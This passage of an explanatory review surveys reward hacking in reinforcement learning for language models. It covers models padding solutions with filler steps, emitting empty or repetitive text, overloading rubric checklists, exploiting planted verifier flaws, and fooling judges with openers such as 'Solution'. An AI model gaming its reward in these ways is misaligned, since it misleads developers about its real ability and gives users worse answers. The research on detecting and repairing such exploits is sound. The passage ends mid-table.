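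The result challenges the idea that gains in mathematics scores come from learning to reason. Xin and colleagues compare the untrained model to a student who knows the material but has poor exam habits, and they tested this by giving each model 64 tries per problem. The untrained model found a right answer to 94.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and the trained models to between 94.0 and 94.4 percent. On AIME, the untrained model solved 63.3 percent, the two models trained on form 66.7 percent, and the model trained on right answers 73.3 percent. So the untrained model could already solve nearly everything that the models trained on form could, while the reward for right answers may have added a little ability on the hardest problems.

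The measured gain from the format reward also depends on how the model's answers are generated. The table uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Xin and colleagues also averaged over 64 randomly sampled answers per MATH-500 problem, which raised the untrained model's accuracy to 61.7 percent. The format-trained model then scored 70.1 percent and the answer-trained one 74.0. By this measure, the format reward added 8.4 points, about two-thirds of the gain from rewarding right answers. Under greedy decoding, it added more than 20.

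Another comparison fits the exam-habits account. Fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted answers, right or wrong, brought accuracy to 71.3 percent, but fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered it to 51.3 percent. The model did better when training selected from its own answers than when it trained the model to imitate other solutions.

The length score led the model to produce some empty text. The model used more words of reflection, especially on hard problems. On one question about dog walkers, it repeatedly wrote that it would solve the problem again, then repeated the same failed derivation almost word for word. Xin and colleagues found that such repetition was uncommon overall. A cruder reward added the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to the score for a right answer. This did much worse, with 52.9 percent of responses cut off for excessive length by step 54.

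### A collapse under the same kind of reward

A small open experiment from 2026 had the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K and rewarded only the use of answer tags. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 43.8 to 100 percent. Accuracy, judged by the last number in each response, fell from 22.8 to 2.5 percent.

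The write-up suggests that once every response has its tags, the advantages go to zero and nothing keeps accuracy from falling. That would explain why the model didn't recover, but most of the drop came earlier, with accuracy down to 6.0 percent by step 20, while the model was still learning the format. A reward weighted 70 percent on accuracy and 30 percent on format avoided the collapse, raising accuracy from 25.8 to 32.5 percent and correct format from 39.0 to 83.8 percent. Each reward was tested in a single run with small test sets, so the size of the collapse may differ in other settings, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise.

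The formula that Wen and colleagues derived for sound reasoning suggests how both results could be true, because it works for any habit and any yes-or-no reward. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that show some habit, $f_1$ the chance that such an attempt has the right format, and $f_0$ the same chance for the others. With $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of attempts with the habit in a large group is

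$$\bar A_{\text{habit}} = \frac{(1-h)(f_1-f_0)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that 80 percent of a model's attempts show full working and the rest only guess. The tags are right in 40 percent of the attempts with working and 60 percent of the guesses. Attempts with working then get an average advantage of −0.08, and guesses get +0.32. Training makes guesses more common, although the reward depends only on the tags. If the 40 and 60 percent figures are swapped, the same reward makes working more common.

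A format reward therefore reinforces whatever habits already accompany good format in that model. A 0.5-billion-parameter model that can barely do the problems is likely to produce tidy format without careful working, though nobody has shown that the small model collapsed because it learned to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had the right format in 87.3 percent of its sampled answers and could solve most of the problems.

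### Why Qwen models gain from almost any reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, provide better evidence that the starting model decides the outcome. They trained ten models with five different rewards, each paying 1 or 0. The gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 after 300 steps, starting from 49.4 percent, were:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
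| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Anything in a box | 13.8 |

The format reward did worst, and its gain was shrinking. The model trained with it reached 71.4 percent at step 150 but finished about eight points lower. In Llama and OLMo models, the rewards that ignored correctness mostly had no effect or lowered performance.

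Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing a Python program and then making up its output, because it could not run code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Under the format reward, the share of answers with code rose to around 90 percent within about 15 training steps.

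They then tested whether the habit was responsible. When they gave the format reward only to responses without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21.0 percent of those answers were right, compared with 40.0 percent of its answers without code. The plain format reward, which had helped Qwen, lowered OLMo's accuracy, but withholding it from responses with Python turned the loss into a gain of 8.9 points.

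A prompt can produce much of the effect of a format reward. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose to 64.4 percent without any training, slightly higher than after 300 steps of training with a format reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of research that reports better reasoning after reinforcement learning. They argue that the trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

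The gains from the coin flip are harder to explain, because random rewards carry no information about any habit. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clip, which limits how far one update can move a probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, but one at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. Over many random updates, this tends to strengthen what the model already prefers. When the researchers removed the clip, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

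Other papers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports the main evidence for memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The review considers the question open, because it also describes work that finds the clip's effect too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that such training can make a skill more usable if prompting can already elicit it.

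Whether the model is recalling answers or returning to its best habit, a format reward has not taught it new mathematics. AIME 2025 is a useful check because its questions were written after the models' training data was collected. On that benchmark, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for rewarding true answers, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The success of format rewards on older benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they would work on a new problem or another model. Xin and colleagues themselves expect little gain unless the base model is already strong at the task.

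### Paying for steps, or for any trace at all

Some developers reward signs that reasoning took place, as well as tags. In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta tested a reward that counts markers such as "Step 1:", "First" and "Next", up to three. A response could earn this reward in full with three such markers and no calculation.

The thesis trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, five times for each of three reward designs. The design that rewarded only accuracy and format reached 48.4 percent on the test set. A design that added terms for length and repetition reached 22.8 percent, and one that also rewarded step markers reached 29.9 percent. The model trained only on accuracy and format still wrote out its steps in 64.9 percent of its answers, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

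Pradipta blames conflicts between the reward terms. The length term may also have contributed, because it rewards longer answers more, up to 500 tokens, whether they are right or wrong. On a problem where every attempt fails, a model could raise its score by writing more and adding step markers. But the designs differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much harm the markers did by themselves.

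Developers may also have to use the reward to get a model to write any trace at all. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to use tools such as file managers and web search safely. Their rubric reward, which runs from −1 to 1, depends on which tools the agent calls, what it passes to them and how it replies to the user, none of which requires a trace. They warn that the model may leave out its reasoning entirely as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria, so they subtract 0.6 from the score if the trace in the final response is empty. They present this penalty as a guard against reward hacking but don't report how often models dropped the trace.

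The penalty strongly discourages empty traces. If four attempts meet the rubric equally well and only one has no trace, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. But the rule checks only whether the trace is empty. A one-sentence promise to be careful avoids the penalty as completely as a real assessment of the risks, and it uses fewer tokens, which are limited. A model that has to be brief could easily learn to write such a sentence.

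With the full reward, Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, while its score for using tools correctly fell only from 83.7 to 79.5. Loye and colleagues varied the rubric's weights and removed its dimensions one at a time, but neither experiment varied the penalty for an empty trace. The safety gains therefore don't show whether the traces that the penalty preserved influenced the agent's actions.

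## How do models exploit scores given step by step?

A *process reward model* (PRM) evaluates the content of the reasoning, unlike a rule that only checks for tags or an empty trace. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a score for each step. Models trained against PRMs have still learned to raise their scores without solving more problems. Which methods work depends on what the PRM learned from its labels and how training combines the step scores.

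### Where step labels come from

Some PRMs learn from human labels, such as those in OpenAI's PRM800K. According to *FreePRM* (2025), human labels are good but expensive, while automatic labels are noisy and take a lot of computation to produce.

A common automatic method labels each step by having a second model, the completer, finish the solution from there several times. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the completer wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. The label therefore records whether the completer can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is true. If each continuation from a false step has a one in ten chance of reaching the right answer, 57 percent of such steps will be labeled correct. On a hard problem, where each continuation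 from a sound step has only a one in twenty chance, about two-thirds of the sound steps will be labeled wrong.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on solutions from an earlier model. As reinforcement learning changes the model, the PRM has to score text that is less and less like its training data. Fresh labels would help, but they usually cost too much to collect throughout a training run.

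Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME (unrelated to the 2026 paper of the same name), builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It compares two language models, a PRM with parameters $\phi$ that keeps learning and a fixed reference model, and scores each token $y_t$ by how much more likely the PRM finds it:

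$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a token whose probability has doubled scores about 0.035. The PRM learns only from answers. Its token scores should add up to a high total for a right answer and a low total for a wrong one. In each round, the model being trained writes four attempts per problem, a program grades the answers, and these grades update the PRM. The model's training combines the token scores with the outcome reward.

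After 240 steps, the model trained this way averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for outcome reward alone. With GRPO the gain was smaller, from 36.1 to 37.8 percent. When Cui and colleagues froze the PRM, it started out accurate but became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while the updated PRMs improved.

Updating the PRM doesn't ensure that credit goes to the right step. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that answer labels constrain only the total of the step scores. If three steps should total 1, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 fit as well as 0, 0 and 1, so credit may go to formatting that happens to accompany right answers. They tested this on ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution. A small PRM trained to predict success only from complete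 solutions scored 25.4 out of 100. Training it to predict success from every partial solution as well raised the score to 39.1, which is still poor.

Even with perfect labels, a PRM would score each step without access to later ones, and correctness labels wouldn't show whether the solution needed that step. The PRM may also penalise useful mistakes, since a wrong attempt can rule out a dead end, as Cui and colleagues note.

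### Padding and repetition

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers plus the PRM's score for every step. One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model wrote "Understand pattern" (0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Solve" (0.93) and many more steps like these, which contain no mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. Even the word "nothing", which scored only 0.13, added to the total, which reached 146.42. In their main setup, a right answer earned a reward of 5, so 39 steps of "nothing" would add more reward than a right answer.

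Accuracy on the MATH test set fell from 24.9 percent before training to 11.2 percent after one pass through the data. A model rewarded only for right answers reached 30.6 percent.

The model can repeat itself instead of adding new filler. When the researchers repeated a middle step in correct solutions, the total score rose above that of the original. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, or adjusting the score for length, could still leave a padded solution ahead. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour during training with two existing types of PRM. The reward climbed quickly and a measure of repeated text neared its maximum, while accuracy fell.

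Padding a solution raises the reward because training adds up the step scores. If a wrong solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, adding ten filler steps that score 0.9 each raises its total from 1.9 to 10.9.

| How the scores are combined | Three steps | With ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.05 |

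A sound solution with four steps scored at 0.95 each has a sum of 3.8. Adding 5 for the right answer brings it to 8.8, still less than the padded failure's 10.9. Padding also raises the mean, because the filler dilutes the bad step. Filler does not change the minimum. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used to rank finished solutions, falls with every extra step, but this also penalizes long, honest solutions.

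### A false step with a high score

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a PRM scoring an impossible step highly. The third step of a solution stated that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No number is both at least 5 and at most −5, but the PRM gave the step 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. No way of combining step scores would fix this, since even taking the minimum helps only if the PRM gives the bad step a low score.

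This example comes from beam search, in which a fixed model proposes several next steps and the search keeps the partial solutions that the PRM rates highest. The model hadn't learned to write this step to get a high score. Liu and colleagues distinguish this kind of exploitation, which happens while a model is in use, from exploitation learned in training. The example shows that the PRM makes such errors, but whether a model would learn to exploit them depends on how often it encounters them during training.

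Song and colleagues argue that annotators and automatic labelling methods tend to favour certain step lengths and stock phrases, so the PRM learns to reward those as well as correct logic. A false step can then score highly because its wording is confident and familiar. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that were unusually active on false steps with high scores. They then averaged out the influence of those features on the score.

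This raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on GSM8K. But it lowered the scores of the overrated steps by only about 0.04 on average, and a reduction of that size would leave the impossible inequalities with scores above 0.93. Style may well contribute to the errors, but the features don't necessarily represent style, since the researchers chose them for their association with overrated steps.

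### Sound steps that lead nowhere

A step can be true and relevant without bringing the answer any closer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. When they summed the step scores, training favoured opening remarks about how to approach the problem over attempts to solve it. The remarks scored well, while a mistake in a calculation risked a low score, so the model learned to plan and then stop.

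Another exploit came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each score. One version subtracted it once per step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to rate.

### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two early repairs for padding. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything positive that remains:

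$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the steps that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 now get 0, 0 and −0.6. A filler step that scores 0.9 also gets 0, so adding it gains nothing, and a step that reads only "nothing" gets −0.67.

Differencing subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so $r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1}$. The second-to-last step keeps its original score, and the last step gets zero because the outcome reward already covers it. When training adds up the rewards from step $k$ onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving only $r_k$ plus the reward for the answer. Extra steps therefore can't make the total grow without limit.

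The table shows accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with greedy decoding and with random sampling.

| Training reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answers | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Right answers and raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Right answers and clipped scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Right answers and differenced scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
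| Right answers, clipped and differenced scores | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but using both scored only about one point higher than rewarding right answers alone. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters. Neither repair corrects the PRM's errors. A false step rated 0.973 avoids the clipping penalty and keeps its full credit under differencing. Clipping also gives all steps above the threshold the same reward, so while it can discourage bad steps, it can't favour a decisive step over a trivial one.

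### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues noticed a mismatch between two uses of PRMs. To choose among finished solutions, researchers usually rank each one by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. To do this with ordinary training code, they reweight each score before summing:

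$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the three example steps total 0.202, and adding the ten filler steps raises the total only to 0.208.

With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent to about 30 percent. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and matched outcome reward's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 percent as many steps.

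Training on step scores alone gave no better final accuracy than training on outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3 percent for step scores and 48.3 percent for outcome reward, but the five benchmark results they list for step scores also average 48.3. A mixed reward, which added answer checks on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that lead came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the mixed reward scored 82.5 percent and the other two each scored 60.0. The mixed reward also came first on the other two base models, by two to three points.

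The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. In every run that used only the PRM, the model eventually learned to raise its score while getting fewer answers right. At step 270, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scored these highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow.

Checking some of the answers fixed this, but a run that doubled the weight on the step scores collapsed in another way. At training step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving no reward to responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

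### Tying each step to the outcome

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changes what the PRM estimates. For each step, it predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$ given that it was still on track before. The reward is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$$

Since $1 - h(t)$ is at most 1, the reward is never positive. Adding the rewards gives the logarithm of a product, which is the estimated probability that the whole solution stays on track:

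$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h(t))$$

If the three example scores are the values of $1 - h(t)$, the total is −1.94, and adding the ten filler steps lowers it to −2.99. A filler step leaves the total unchanged only if the PRM assigns zero probability to it doing harm.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of step reward, with and without answer checks. The averages below are simple means of their scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

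| Step reward | Answers also checked | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | No | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PURE | No | 76.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| CRM | No | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| PRIME | Yes | 81.2% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| PURE | Yes | 82.4% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| CRM | Yes | 80.4% | 33.3% | 49.7% |

CRM did much better than the other step rewards when nothing checked the answers, and it didn't drift into repetition. Adding answer checks to CRM lowered its AIME score by ten points, but that is a difference of only three problems, so the AIME figures should be read with caution.

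Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from a 1999 theorem that adding the change in some measure of progress to the true reward leaves the best strategy the same. But without answer checks there is no true reward, so the model maximises only the PRM's estimate of success. CRM gives that estimate a clearer meaning, but the model can still exploit errors in it, and longer training might expose some.

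CRM also needs labels that mark the first error in each wrong solution. Without them, its accuracy at picking the best of 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems fell from 56.6 to 38.2 percent. Labeling a tenth of the data raised it to 47.6 percent. CRM's training treats every step as sound when a solution reaches the right answer, so it would count the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found as good reasoning.

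Zhang and colleagues also report that CRM made the model more reflective as accuracy rose, but they measured reflection by counting phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check", which a model can write without checking anything.

### When the checker makes no mistakes

Many of these problems come from a PRM that misjudges steps. A student project at Stanford removed that source of error by using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target and must use each number exactly once. The students taught Qwen2.5-0.5B to write each operation on its own line, along with the numbers still available, so that a program could check without error whether each step was legal.

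In one example, the target was 91 and the numbers were 79, 8, 27 and 47. The model wrote 79 + 47 = 126, then 126 − 27 = 99, then 99 − 8 = 91. Every step is valid, and the trace reaches the target. But the final answer was ((126 − 27) − 8), which uses 126, a number the problem hadn't supplied. Replacing 126 with (79 + 47) would have made the answer correct. A reward for valid steps doesn't penalise this error because it occurs in the final answer.

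The students compared several rewards over 50 training steps, using a method similar to GRPO. They tested each model on 50 new problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Training reward | Single attempts that succeeded | Problems solved at least once | Different responses per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial teaching | 27.4% | 70% | 13.2 |
| Right answers | 52.4% | 70% | 8.7 |
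| Right answers and valid steps | 37.3% | 42% | 1.7 |

Rewarding valid steps produced a worse model than rewarding answers alone. When every attempt at a problem failed, the step reward still gave the highest score to the attempt with the cleanest steps. The model settled on a few safe patterns and stopped multiplying and dividing. Asked to make 40 from 96, 74, 94 and 54, the answer-trained model often found (74 − 54) × (96 − 94), while several of the models trained with step rewards tended to produce (74 − 54) + (96 − 94), which equals 22.

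With this reward, 107 of 800 attempts had illegal numbers in the final answer, compared with 274 for the answer-trained model. The count rose to 357 when the students gave extra credit for longer valid work in correct attempts, perhaps because longer traces contain more intermediate numbers to confuse with the original ones. Rewarding valid traces only when the answer was right raised single-attempt success to 46.6 percent, still below the result from rewarding answers alone. These were short runs with one very small model, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

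## How do models exploit a written rubric?

A program can check a move in Countdown perfectly, but no program can tell whether medical advice is sound. For open-ended tasks like this, developers often use a rubric reward, which is the weighted share of the listed criteria that the verifier marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights, so a response scores higher by avoiding those faults.

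Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- explains which symptoms need emergency care (weight 5)
- mentions that the dose of fever medicine depends on the baby's weight (weight 3)
- mentions giving fluids (weight 2)

If the verifier marks the first and third criteria as met, the reward is (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Adding the sentence "The right dose of fever medicine depends on your baby's weight" raises the reward to 1, although the parent still doesn't know how much to give. A response with both reminders but no emergency advice gets 0.5.

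GRPO magnifies this gain, as it does with a format bonus. If four attempts all mention fluids and leave out the emergency advice, but only one mentions the dose, that one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed their reward. Adding a mention of a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

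### A verifier that gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a training-data company, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such a reward. They used GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

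A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts never affected training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 percent of the criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. They defined the *exploitation rate* as

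$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If a model newly earns credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one weighted 3, the rate is 30 percent.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
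| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the new credit given by the weak verifier was for criteria that the panel thought the response didn't meet. In medicine, two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise.

The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. A verifier that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria by chance, and counting only new credits picks out many of those mistakes. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the weak verifier's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 24.6 to 37.9 percent by step 250, then fell to 36.0 percent by step 450.

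HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The one trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 percent and stayed near that score.

The 15 to 28 percent that remained with the strong verifier is harder to interpret. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, the strong verifier matched the experts almost exactly as well as the panel's unanimous verdict did. When the verifier and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be wrong.

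Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier had given credit in each of 53,447 rejected cases, then sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented.

| What the verifier accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a daily limit, but the response gives only the dose |
| Something implied or missing, as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for seeing a doctor, but the response only recommends the visit |
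| An imprecise match | 29.4% | The criterion says the dose depends on weight, but the response says it depends on age |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. These proportions barely changed during training.

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those responses without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

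The same measurements show how much a model gains from seeing the rubric. The untrained model earned 75 percent of the panel's medical reward when the rubric was in its prompt, while the model trained by the weak verifier never exceeded 38 percent without it. This suggests that many of the criteria reward knowing what to include more than they reward medical ability the model lacks.

### A rubric that leaves things out

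A verifier that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse response if the rubric leaves out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the untrained one. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they compared the responses without it.

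Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that a response can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4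 percent. Responses nearly tripled in length, and the number of false claims grew along with the total number of claims.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Judges with these instructions will mark down the kind of response that the rubric encourages. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where criteria about faults carry 22.5 percent of the weight and the overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation correlational, and they ran each training setup only once.

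*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes more of it to summing the criteria. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on a held-out set of criteria agreed by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The held-out criteria concern whether the response gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. One response advised calling emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters.

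The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The held-out score rose to 34.9. Having the verifier give one score for the whole list also worked, with a held-out score of 36.7. Making responses 42 percent shorter barely helped, and the score was 27.1.

If all three criteria in the fever example were grouped, the two reminders would earn no points without the emergency advice. But every version scored far below the untrained model. With several groups, a response can make up for failing one by satisfying another, and adding material still raises the score. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little, and the researchers also had to rewrite them. So how the scores are combined explains part of the damage, and what the criteria leave out probably explains some of the rest.

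*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) breaks the total score into separate dimensions and finds another form of rubric hacking that a rising total hides.

### Planting a flaw on purpose

In ordinary training, it is difficult to know which of a verifier's quirks a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the quirks themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric and another looks for a chosen feature, such as the response praising itself. The training reward is

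$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present. Because the researchers know both parts, they can see when the reward rises without any improvement in the clean score.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health, with one planted feature per run. The table shows when exploitation began and how each model then scored on a benchmark for the same kind of task. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark.

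| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions: onset | Instructions: score | Health: onset | Health: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| A particular layout | Step 301 | 27.3 | None seen | – |
| Phrases of blessing | None seen | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |

Every model that exploited its bonus did worse than the model trained on the clean score, and four of the six also did worse than the untrained model.

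Wang and colleagues found that the model generally discovered features sooner if they tended to appear in good responses during the first 60 steps. Training on the clean score strengthens such features along with the rest of the response, much as a format reward strengthens habits that accompany tidy tags. Self-praise mostly appeared in weaker responses early on, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The model usually adopted a feature quickly after discovering it, except for the layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66 percent of the time even when told to.

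The researchers added the flaws themselves, so CHERRL can't show how often real verifiers have them. A model can also go a whole training run without exploiting a flaw, as happened in two runs, although it might have exploited the flaw in a longer run.

Knowing the onset also let them test ways of detecting it. An AI agent that compared early and late responses, without seeing the clean scores, found all six onsets and was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three.

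### Credit for starting to reason

Some judges give credit for text with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was judging each response by comparing it with a reference answer. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted as correct.

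Zhao and colleagues then gave ten contentless responses, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. For the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step", the judges wrongly said yes at these rates:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
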